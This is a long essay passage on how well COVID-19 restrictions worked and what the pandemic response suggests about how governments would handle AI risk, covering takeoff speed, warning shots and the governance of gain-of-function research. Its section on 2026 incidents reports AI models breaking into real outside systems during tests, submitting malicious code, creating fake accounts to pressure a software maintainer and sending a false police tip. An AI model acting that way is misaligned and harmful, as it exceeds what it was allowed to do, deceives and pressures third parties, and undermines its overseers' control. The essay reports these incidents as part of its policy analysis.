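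The constant-transmission model is a weak baseline because it assumes that nobody changed their behaviour and no government intervened. Outperforming it shows that transmission fell as deaths rose, but not whether laws or fear caused the fall. The team also chose places with a clear peak and decline, where a feedback model was more likely to do well.

Pant and colleagues prove that, for a given R0, a model that ignores people's reactions never predicts a smaller epidemic than one that includes them, and usually predicts a larger one. Researchers will therefore credit a policy with saving too many lives if they assume that, without it, people would have carried on as normal while others died.

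### A rival explanation

*There Is No Control System For COVID*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that people's reactions regulated the epidemic like a thermostat. By November 2020, the virus had infected about 20 per cent of people in Florida and 12 per cent in California. Floridians spent about 20 per cent more time outside their homes than Californians. Yet in the standard model, cutting Florida's transmission by 20 per cent would have left only 0.75 per cent of its people infected, and a 3 per cent cut would have been enough to match California. The post argues that people could not have controlled transmission so precisely, since they learn about infections weeks late and cannot finely adjust their behaviour. Data on movements and close contacts also showed no changes of the required size.

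The alternative is that only some people are vulnerable at any one time, and who they are changes. In the post's main example, each case exposes ten people, but only 20 per cent of the population can catch the virus that week, so R0 is 2. A first wave infects many of the vulnerable and then fades. Each week, people from the general population replace a tenth of the vulnerable group. These newcomers are less likely to be immune, so infections can continue at a fairly steady level. In a version fitted to Florida, a 20 per cent cut in transmission reduces the share infected from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, which is much closer to the real difference between the two states.

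Feedback could keep Florida's transmission rate within 3 per cent of California's without anyone aiming for that. If people in Florida were too relaxed, cases rose until they became more careful. Two places that start with the same number of cases and end within a factor of ten of each other 42 rounds of infection later must have had average Rs within about 6 per cent, regardless of what kept their case numbers close. Delays make feedback overshoot, which produces waves like those seen in the pandemic.

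The absence of a signal in the movement data is a better objection, but only a partial one, because phones record trips but not whether people wore masks, opened windows or met outdoors.

The vulnerability model has serious problems of its own. It reproduces California's winter surge only if the vulnerable share rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and there is no independent evidence that this happened. The model also does not easily fit outbreaks in prisons and meat plants, where the virus sometimes infected more than half of the people within a short time. The post suggests that such places make more people vulnerable, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test. Nobody has identified what would make an ordinary person safe one month and vulnerable the next. One reader proposed vitamin D, but another pointed to a study in which people's vitamin D levels stayed fairly stable over three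 years.

Something like shifting vulnerability could still be part of the explanation, because how much contact people have with others changes over time. A student who sees nobody in July may share a house with five others in October. Such changes would slow an epidemic alongside caution, so a model that includes only caution may overstate how much caution slowed it.

### Did the measures cut transmission?

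Feedback models mostly treat laws and voluntary caution as one reaction. To separate their effects, researchers need to compare places or dates with different rules but otherwise similar conditions. Such comparisons are hard to find because governments usually imposed rules when people were already frightened.

The most influential early estimate came from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, who published *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* in June 2020. They used deaths in 11 countries to estimate infections and then the reproduction number, R. They concluded that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81 per cent and that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May.

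Their model allowed R to change only on the dates when governments introduced a measure, so it attributed any voluntary change to the nearest measure. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues replied in *Nature* that the measures had followed one another too closely for the model to separate their effects. The problem was clearest in Sweden, where R fell without a lockdown. The model attributed most of that fall to a ban on public events, although similar bans seemed to do very little elsewhere. The statistician Simon Wood later reconstructed British infections from death records and found that infections had probably begun to fall before the full lockdown of late March 2020.

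Wood's result counts against giving the stay-at-home order all the credit, but it does not show that policy had no effect. The government had already advised people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact on 16 March, and schools closed four days later. The 3.1 million figure has the further weakness that it compares Europe with an imaginary Europe where people did nothing while millions died, a problem that Pant and colleagues make precise in their theorem. Policy must have saved fewer lives than that, although nobody knows how many fewer.

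Jan Brauner and colleagues (2021) studied 41 countries, whose governments had introduced measures in more varied orders. They estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people reduced R by 42 per cent and that closing schools and universities reduced it by 38 per cent. Adding a stay-at-home order to other measures reduced R by only about a further 13 per cent, and the uncertainty range included zero. If that is right, the harshest rule was among the least useful, because less drastic ones had already prevented most contacts.

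The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson separated the effect of legal orders from voluntary behaviour by comparing neighbouring areas with different rules, using phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points. People stayed away mainly because they were afraid, and deaths in the news affected them more than the law did. However, the study measured shopping, not infection, and an order in one county may also have alarmed people in the next.

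Randomised evidence is rare. The best-known example is a trial by Jason Abaluck and colleagues in 600 villages in Bangladesh. In a random half of the villages, a campaign gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Mask use rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. The effect is modest, but feedback could make it larger if it lasted. In the toy model, a permanent 10 per cent cut in transmission from an R0 of 3 lowers steady infections by 15 per cent.

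The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the wider literature in August 2023. It found clear evidence that packages of strict measures had reduced transmission, and that limits on social contact generally had the largest effect. The packages therefore worked, at least for a time, but the effect of any single measure is much less certain because nearly all the studies were observational and governments almost never used one measure by itself.

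### Did they cut deaths?

A measure can reduce transmission for a month without reducing deaths over two years, because people may relax sooner when cases are low, or catch the virus in the next wave instead. Measures in the spring of 2020 prevented deaths over the longer period only if the people they protected were never infected, or were infected later, after they had been vaccinated or treatment had improved.

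Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined studies of the first wave and estimated that stricter rules in Europe and the United States reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 per cent. Their figure compares stricter governments with more lenient ones, so it does not measure the effect of doing nothing. Lim and colleagues cite this work but reject the conclusion that the measures were ineffective. We should expect a weak correlation between strictness and deaths if every society eventually had to react strongly enough to stop the epidemic from growing.

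The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a very different conclusion in its November 2025 report on political decisions. It cited modelling which suggested that locking down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the government did, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. The inquiry also found that earlier, milder action might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

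An earlier lockdown would very plausibly have saved lives, because infections had been doubling every three or four days and a week's delay could have multiplied them about fourfold. The exact number is much less certain, because it depends on a model's assumption about how much of the fall in transmission was due to the lockdown. If Wood is right that infections were already falling, imposing the legal order earlier would have saved fewer people than if everything that frightened them had also happened earlier. The count also stops on 1 July, and some of those who survived would have been at risk again in the second wave, which killed more people in England than the first.

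The inquiry's estimate concerns the timing of measures and the 3 per cent figure concerns their strictness, so both can be roughly right. In an epidemic that doubles twice a week, a mild measure can prevent more deaths than a severe one imposed a week later.

### New Zealand, Sweden and the United States

Excess deaths, the number above what past years would predict, compare countries better than official COVID-19 deaths because they do not depend on testing. The WHO estimated that the United States had about 140 excess deaths per 100,000 people per year in 2020 and 2021, and Sweden about 56. New Zealand had slightly fewer deaths than expected.

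New Zealand is the clearest case in which policy changed the outcome. The government aimed for zero community transmission and reached it, so infections did not settle at the level people could tolerate. Transmission stayed at or near zero for most of the next 18 months. By the time the virus spread widely in 2022, more than 90 per cent of people aged 12 and over had received two doses of vaccine. It helped enormously that New Zealand is a remote island country and that the virus arrived late. Britain is also an island country, but by mid-March 2020 it already had far more infections than officials could trace.

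Sweden's experience supports both sides. The country kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open, and its excess deaths over the whole pandemic were among the lowest in Europe, so critics of lockdowns understandably cite it. But by the end of 2020 Sweden had reported roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway, a neighbour with a similar health system. The gap narrowed later, partly because Norway had more deaths than expected in 2022. Sweden also did more to limit contact than its reputation suggests. The government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved older pupils to remote teaching, and many Swedes followed advice to stay at home. Sweden's commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that the country had been right to avoid a lockdown but should have taken stronger measures early on.

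The United States fared badly against COVID-19 even though the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to handle outbreaks, had ranked it first in the world. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared infections and death rates across 177 countries and found that preparedness scores predicted neither. Trust in government and trust between people were better predictors. They estimated that the world would have had about 13 per cent fewer infections if every country had as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40 per cent fewer if every country had a similarly high level of trust between people.

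Those percentages are valid only if trust caused the difference. High-trust countries also tend to have less corruption and poverty, and researchers cannot randomly assign trust to countries. Responsiveness is a possible mechanism, because people who believe official warnings may react before deaths rise, but the study by Lim and colleagues did not measure trust.

Later work partly supported the preparedness scores. Older populations suffer more deaths from COVID-19, and countries with good records report more of them, so well-prepared countries can look worse than they are. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared each country's excess deaths with the number its age structure would predict, and found that countries with higher scores had done better. However, the result disappeared when the team used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist*, and some of its members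 help to produce the index. The scores probably measure useful resources, such as laboratories and trained staff, but not whether leaders will use them.

### The case that restrictions made little difference

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make the best-known recent case against the restrictions in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). Democratic-led states generally kept businesses and schools closed longer than Republican-led ones, but Macedo and Lee find no clear difference in COVID-19 deaths between the two groups before vaccines became available. After that, they find, Republican-led states did worse because fewer people there got vaccinated. They add that planners had described the evidence for such measures as weak in documents from before 2020, and that officials and scientists treated reasonable critics as dangerous.

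The feedback models are not a full answer to this argument. They explain why R and average strictness could be similar in states with different policies. But if stricter rules had lowered R0 or strengthened people's reaction to infection, the Democratic states should have had fewer deaths, unless something else cancelled the benefit. An equal number of deaths is therefore better evidence against the restrictions than an equal R.

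Early outbreaks may well have cancelled out any effect of policy in the year's totals. The virus struck New York and New Jersey before anyone knew how far it had spread, and thousands of people there had caught it before any order took effect. Brian Neelon and colleagues (2021) followed the states over time. States with Republican governors had lower death rates until early July 2020 and higher ones from then until mid-December, when vaccination was only just beginning. A total for the year hides this reversal. The study does not prove that policy caused the reversal, since the virus was also moving into new regions and Republican voters may have been less cautious under any rules.

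The comparison also can't show whether the first restrictions worked, because both groups of states closed schools and discouraged gatherings in March 2020. It can only show whether long restrictions worked better than shorter ones.

A 2023 study of the American states by Bollyky and colleagues found some evidence for each side. Adjusted for age and existing illness, Arizona's death rate was about four times Hawaii's. States with more mandates had fewer infections, but only vaccination was clearly linked to fewer deaths. Macedo and Lee are probably right that long closures in the United States saved fewer lives than supporters promised. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that nothing governments did before the vaccine mattered.

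### Were they worth the cost?

A measure can save lives and still be a mistake if it does more harm than good. The Royal Society left such harms out of its review. Macedo and Lee complain that American officials often did the same when they made policy.

Whether an earlier lockdown in England would have been worth its cost depends heavily on values and assumptions. Suppose it would have saved 23,000 people, as the inquiry estimated, and that each would have lived another ten healthy years. The benefit is about £7 billion if a healthy year of life is valued at £30,000, the British health service's usual upper limit, and about £16 billion at the Treasury's figure of £70,000. The British economy was about a quarter smaller in April 2020 than in February, so if lockdown caused the whole fall, a week of it cost around £10 billion in lost output. An extra week would then have been worth its cost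 at the Treasury's figure but not at the health service's.

But the lockdown caused only part of the fall. If British shoppers behaved like the Americans Goolsbee and Syverson studied, fear caused most of it. An earlier lockdown might also have ended earlier, because infections would have peaked at a lower level. Both points favour acting early, but they are much weaker reasons for restrictions that continued for months after people had learned which activities were dangerous.

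Long restrictions are hardest to defend in schools. American eighth-graders' average mathematics scores fell by 8 points between 2019 and 2022, the largest drop since the tests began in 1990. The 2023 study by Bollyky and colleagues found no link between state-level school closures and test scores, perhaps because closures varied widely within each state. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and a study of young pupils' reading there found no learning loss.

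## Does the response to COVID-19 predict the response to AI?

Writers on AI risk have mostly focused on what the pandemic showed about the people in charge, and less on whether the restrictions of 2020 did more good than harm. Experts had warned of a pandemic, and when it came, everyone could see how ministers and the public behaved. Some writers concluded that governments would mishandle advanced AI too, while others became more hopeful after watching the same events.

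### Learning, warnings and agreement

Many people hope for a slow takeoff because it would leave time to react. By a common definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna lists three advantages that people expect from a slow takeoff: institutions could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. She argues that the pandemic offered all three and that most of the world's institutions wasted them.

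Her example of failed learning is SARS, which infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003. SARS patients were most contagious when they were clearly ill, so hospitals could stop outbreaks by isolating the sick. COVID-19 also spread from people without symptoms, and measures that had worked against SARS were no longer enough. Similarly, methods that keep weaker AI systems safe may fail on more capable ones. (Krakovna also lists higher virulence among the differences. That is wrong if it means deadliness, because SARS killed about one patient in ten.)

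Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. In March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. To act in time, a government had to move before most people agreed, and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expects people to call AI risk overblown until it is too late, and doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve first.

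Places that had suffered from an earlier outbreak tended to learn from it, while those that had not experienced it directly mostly did not. South Korea had 186 cases of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. Its parliament then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and by late February 2020 the country was testing thousands of people a day. Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, also reacted early. If AI follows the same pattern, other companies may not learn from an accident at one company.

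Krakovna returned to the argument after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. British ministers had put off a lockdown against the earlier Alpha variant partly because they did not want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading locally. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones.

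### Would AI allow more time?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he expects decision-makers to have years to act in a slow takeoff.

A rough calculation supports him. Uncontrolled infections doubled every three or four days, so a two-month delay allowed about 17 doublings, a more than 100,000-fold increase. If a dangerous AI ability doubled every six months, 17 doublings would take more than eight years. The comparison is optimistic about AI, though, because nobody knows how many doublings separate a tolerable system from a catastrophic one.

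Two months may also be the wrong figure to compare. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus could cause a serious outbreak, and most governments did not stockpile supplies. They moved quickly only when hospitals were filling. Shah himself pointed out that AI may never produce a specific crisis that speeds up decisions. Without one, governments work at their normal pace. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024.

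Shah also argued that companies decide which AI systems to build and could avoid deploying a dangerous one, whereas nobody can stop nature from producing new pathogens. He expects the underlying causes of misalignment to change little as systems become more powerful, so researchers could find and fix them in weaker systems first. If he is right, SARS is a poor precedent, because SARS and COVID-19 were caused by different viruses. But evidence about viruses cannot show whether his prediction about future AI systems is correct.

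Shah also argued that governments failed because the pandemic posed new problems. Mask shortages, for example, were harder to solve when every country needed masks at once. Other readers replied that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, and Shah conceded that novelty did not explain the failure.

Shah also noted that one can easily draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic. People reduced COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone who simply extrapolated would expect AI to do serious harm but not to cause extinction. He did not believe that argument either, but offered it to people who infer directly from civilisation's past failures that it will fail with AI.

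### Will AI risk become a partisan issue?

The computer engineer Wei Dai thought Krakovna was too hopeful. She was pessimistic only if institutions stayed as they were, but Wei Dai saw little reason to expect them to improve, because political dysfunction is so well known that people would already have made any easy fixes. Wei Dai also predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that dangerous AI would easily find human allies who would obstruct an effective response.

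The pandemic became politicised. By late 2021 Republicans in the United States were much less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated, although the vaccine protected both equally well. Political opposition to restrictions could be stronger with AI. A virus has no investors or customers, while AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from products that more than a billion people use. Many people therefore already have their own reasons to oppose restrictions on a dangerous system, even if it does nothing to win their support.

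A good policy can also fail without partisan conflict, when its supporters put other programmes first. In 2021 the Biden administration drew up a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics and asked Congress for about half of it. As the wider spending bill shrank, the pandemic money fell to about $2.7 billion. Few politicians objected to preparing for pandemics, but Democrats fought harder for programmes such as free preschool, which Democratic voters wanted and Republicans opposed.

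### The late, strong reaction

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks), posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2020, is more hopeful. It argues that pessimists were right about poor planning but badly underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was close.

The evidence consists of predictions that turned out too gloomy. The economist Robin Hanson warned in March that governments which copied only a few surface features of China's lockdown should not have high hopes. Countries from New Zealand to Germany copied only some features and still suppressed their first waves. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown closely enough, but compliance was higher than expected. The pandemic researcher Tara Kirk Sell admitted that she had little faith in US stay-at-home orders until she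 saw them work.

The post calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, mock Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". It is a strong aversion to immediate danger that fades when the danger recedes. This aversion and people's quick access to news about case numbers would together explain why R stayed near 1 in many places that had no coherent plan.

One of the failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its error came from wrong medical data. On 1 March, Wei Dai predicted that half of the world would be infected and that between 190 and 760 million people would die. The think tank Chatham House cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. The forecast implied that roughly 5 to 20 per cent of infected people would die, but early data had greatly exaggerated how many patients needed hospital care. The post puts the death rate at about 2 per cent even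 if hospitals could not cope at all, which would have meant about 78 million deaths with half of the world infected. Strong reactions can explain only part of the remaining error, since vaccines also saved many lives.

The better evidence that observers underestimated the reaction comes from predictions about whether governments would order lockdowns and whether people would obey, because these predictions do not depend on the death rate.

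The post also describes limits to the effect, which depends on people having some warning and reliable information about the current danger. The same late reaction would have stopped the virus if its R0 had been between 1.5 and 2, but would clearly have been inadequate at an R0 of 8. The post then describes a hypothetical AI crisis that builds over a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, nobody learns from small disasters, and officials insist there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly and governments ban or restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late.

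Self-interest is one reason to expect such a reaction. Before the pandemic, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the United States should be willing to pay trillions of dollars to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about Americans alive today. In a population of 330 million, that reduction would prevent 3.3 million expected deaths. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so the reduction would be worth $33 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy. However, a government has to believe in the risk before it will pay to reduce it, and a possible future catastrophe is much harder to believe in than a pandemic that is already filling hospitals.

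One reader of the post objected that the reaction depended on an unusual fact about infectious disease, which is that people who stayed at home in March 2020 protected themselves as well as others. Fear kept more Americans out of shops that spring than legal orders did. Someone who stops using chatbots gains almost no protection from a catastrophe caused by another person's AI, and a company that stops training AI while its rivals continue may lose customers to them. Most of the reaction to AI would therefore have to come from governments and from agreements between companies, and governments responded more slowly than individuals in 2020.

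Another reader thought that late restrictions on AI might stop working, whereas staying indoors worked as well against COVID-19 in April 2020 as in March. If governments limited the computing power that companies could use, researchers would have a strong incentive to use it more efficiently, and better algorithms could make the limits useless within a few years.

### Virus research as an easier test

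In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed gain-of-function research as a harder test of government than the lockdowns. This research alters pathogens in ways that can make them more contagious or harmful, usually to predict how they will evolve or to design vaccines. A laboratory accident with such a pathogen could start a pandemic, and some people think one did in Wuhan in 2019. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but even if the virus arose naturally, the pandemic shows how much damage an escaped virus could do.

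Soares considered restricting risky virus research far easier than restricting AI. Governments often fund the research themselves, only a few researchers want to do it, and the world had just lost millions of lives and trillions of dollars to a pandemic. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments could not agree to ban risky virus research even after the pandemic, he argued, nobody should rely on a warning shot to make them act sensibly on AI. He acknowledged that sympathetic advisers might be more senior by the next crisis, but asked why they should have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

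Critics replied with cases where governments had acted well before a disaster:

| Hazard | What governments did | What made action easier |
|---|---|---|
| The Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits | Helped to get systems repaired before 2000 | A fixed deadline, and owners who would bear the losses |
| Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991 | The United States paid to secure and dismantle them | A low cost compared with the defence budget, and willing partners |
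| Asteroids | NASA found over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide | A cheap search that threatened nobody's income |

These cases show that governments sometimes prepare for unlikely disasters. They are a weaker reply to Soares, because none required a powerful industry to give up a profitable product. His supporters added that earlier successes were not enough, because AI would be harder to manage than anything governments had handled so far.

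The failure on virus research is also only one case. Governments are large and inconsistent, and they sometimes succeed at a difficult task after failing at an easier one. It was also unclear how hard anyone had tried. Soares wrote of a "valiant effort" by people worried about catastrophic risks, but one reader asked which campaigns and policy papers this meant. A reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic had found that policy surprisingly easy to influence.

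Someone also asked whether Soares's estimate would change if governments restricted the research within the next year. Governments did not restrict it in that time, but the United States did later.

### What the United States did about it

American restrictions on such research began before COVID-19. The Obama administration paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a review panel in 2017. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Funding agencies decided which projects went to the panel.

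The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 5 May, directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and to suspend it at home until a new policy was ready. That policy was due within 120 days, by 2 September. Within 180 days, the order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal money, along with proposed legislation if officials lacked the necessary powers.

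In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced it would terminate or suspend projects that met the order's definition. In July it suspended 40 of them. According to Britschgi, many of the 40 involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a longtime critic of the research, accused NIH staff of failing to report dozens of virus projects that should have been on the list. The NIH insisted it strongly supported the order. The September deadline passed without a policy.

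The administration issued one on 20 July 2026, 321 days late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to drugs, if the consequences for society could be severe. Research with only a potential for such results needs review by a single independent body outside the researchers' institutions. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

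The policy still depends heavily on scientists reporting their own work. They first judge whether it covers their proposals, although funding agencies must check them and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say are not covered each year. Institutions without federal funding need not comply. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Purely computational work, including using software to design new pathogens, remains legal unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. An official group will monitor how biology and AI develop together.

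CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the new rules were planned to start in mid-November 2026. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their internal review bodies. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the rules' broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

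Soares was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that the United States would not act, but not if he meant that governments would not act quickly or together. The ban came more than six years after the pandemic began and covers only one government's funding. It also complicates Wei Dai's prediction, because politicisation helped to produce it. Officials who blamed a laboratory for the pandemic, including the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., took office after an election in which the handling of COVID-19 was a partisan grievance.

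### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The international response to COVID-19 has been slower still. Countries decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries where new pathogens appear would share samples and genetic data with laboratories, and in return the WHO would get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines.

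Countries cannot ratify the WHO pandemic agreement until they settle its annex (Deutschlandfunk, *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Diplomats reported significant progress and plan three more sessions in early 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). The United States will probably not take part, since it says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026 (Rebel News, *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, 2026).

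Governments moved much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Within five months, they had adopted a convention that required countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. They already had a suitable forum in the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they had to share only information, not products. An AI treaty that required companies to report accidents would be more like the nuclear convention, while one that shared out access to valuable models would run into the same kind of dispute as the pathogen annex.

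### Can a crisis produce good rules?

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider binding international rules on frontier AI close to impossible at the moment, mainly because the United States and China each put national advantage first. They argue that a crisis might change this, but only if people prepare for it.

They compare three earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led governments to create the Financial Stability Board and adopt stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority to lead. COVID-19 did far more damage than either, yet in their view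 it produced few, if any, lasting international institutions or rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success after 2008 to four conditions. The crisis harmed all the major economies at once, experts understood how it had spread, central banks and other suitable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the power to act quickly. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to tell which of the four conditions mattered. The team also deliberately chose dissimilar cases, and many people would dispute that the banking reforms succeeded.

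An AI accident might not meet these conditions, even if they are the right ones. If an American company's system caused a disaster abroad, other governments would have someone to blame, as they did with China in 2020, and the company would hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. The paper therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency roles and building ways to shut models down. London's sewers are an encouraging precedent because Bazalgette's plan was ready before the Great Stink.

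Emergency powers prepared in advance can be used beyond their legal limits or outlast their purpose. Critics of Soares cited the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that governments can respond strongly to a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. The National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this. In March 2020, American border officials began using a public-health order to expel migrants. They used it more than two million times, and it remained in force until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had ended.

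An agency that could shut down AI models at short notice could also use that power to protect favoured companies or suppress tools the government disliked. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to have defined triggers and democratic oversight. They also warn that countries left out of the preparations would have rules imposed on them, as happened to many poorer countries after 2008. Automatic expiry dates would be another useful limit. Legislators will find these limits easier to agree on before a crisis, when no official yet holds the powers.

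### The incidents of 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 came closer to a direct test. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), described a test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

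| Date in 2026 | Response | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | OpenAI | Temporary |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | OpenAI | New safeguards, then training resumed |
| 4 October | "Super Intelligence Force" announced | President Trump | A task force |
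| 9 October | Live internet access suspended for all internal evaluations | Anthropic | A company rule |
| 30 November | "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI proposed | Prime Minister Andy Burnham | A proposal for international talks in 2027 |

The companies reacted quickly, which is consistent with the test-run post. OpenAI's longer-lasting changes came with its September pause, which began after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These safeguards remain in place, though the pause lasted only 11 days.

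The sequence also gives Krakovna some support. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had breached another company, and it had paused some training in August, but a model still got online in September. Detection was also slow, and institutions cannot act on a warning sign until someone notices it. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

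OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strict version of the self-interest objection, since the company stopped some of its work without a binding agreement that its rivals would do the same. But a pause of a week or two sets a company back far less than a pause of a year. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart, Anthropic can restore internet access to its evaluations whenever it chooses, and neither company's decision binds a competitor.

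Governments mostly produced statements and new committees. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), but he announced the task force less than three weeks later. In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These changes of tone suggest that the American government has not settled on a position. That is better than the firm opposition Wei Dai feared, but still far from a law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

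The incidents did little damage, so they resemble the SARS outbreak of 2003 more than the pandemic of 2020. They show how companies respond to a small, embarrassing warning, but they are much weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a deadly disaster.

### How much should one precedent count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show how far COVID-19 should change anyone's mind. Suppose that in 2019 someone gave a 50 per cent chance that governments would respond effectively to a serious AI warning shot. By 2022 they had not banned risky virus research. Governments that were capable of an effective AI response might still have failed at this half of the time, since every government neglects many problems. Incapable governments might have failed 90 per cent of the time. The new estimate is:

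(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.36

The failure lowers the estimate from 50 to 36 per cent, which is a substantial drop but does not prove that the situation is hopeless. If there is an even chance that virus policy has no bearing on AI policy, the estimate falls only to about 43 per cent.

We can now include the American ban of 2026, ignoring that last doubt. If capable governments that had failed by 2022 would adopt a late and partial ban by 2026 half of the time, and incapable ones 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises from 36 to 48 per cent, almost back to where it began. Different assumptions would give different numbers, but someone who became much more pessimistic in 2022 because of virus research should have regained some optimism by now.

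Critics can list ten failures in the pandemic response, from missing masks to late lockdowns. Together these provide little more evidence than two or three independent failures would, because the same governments made many of the mistakes within a few months, often for the same reasons. Treating all ten as independent, and each as informative as the failure on virus research, would wrongly lower the estimate from 50 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The calculation should also include the successes of South Korea and New Zealand. Krakovna, who did more than most to publicise the comparison, said that the COVID-19 response had only slightly changed her view of AI risk.

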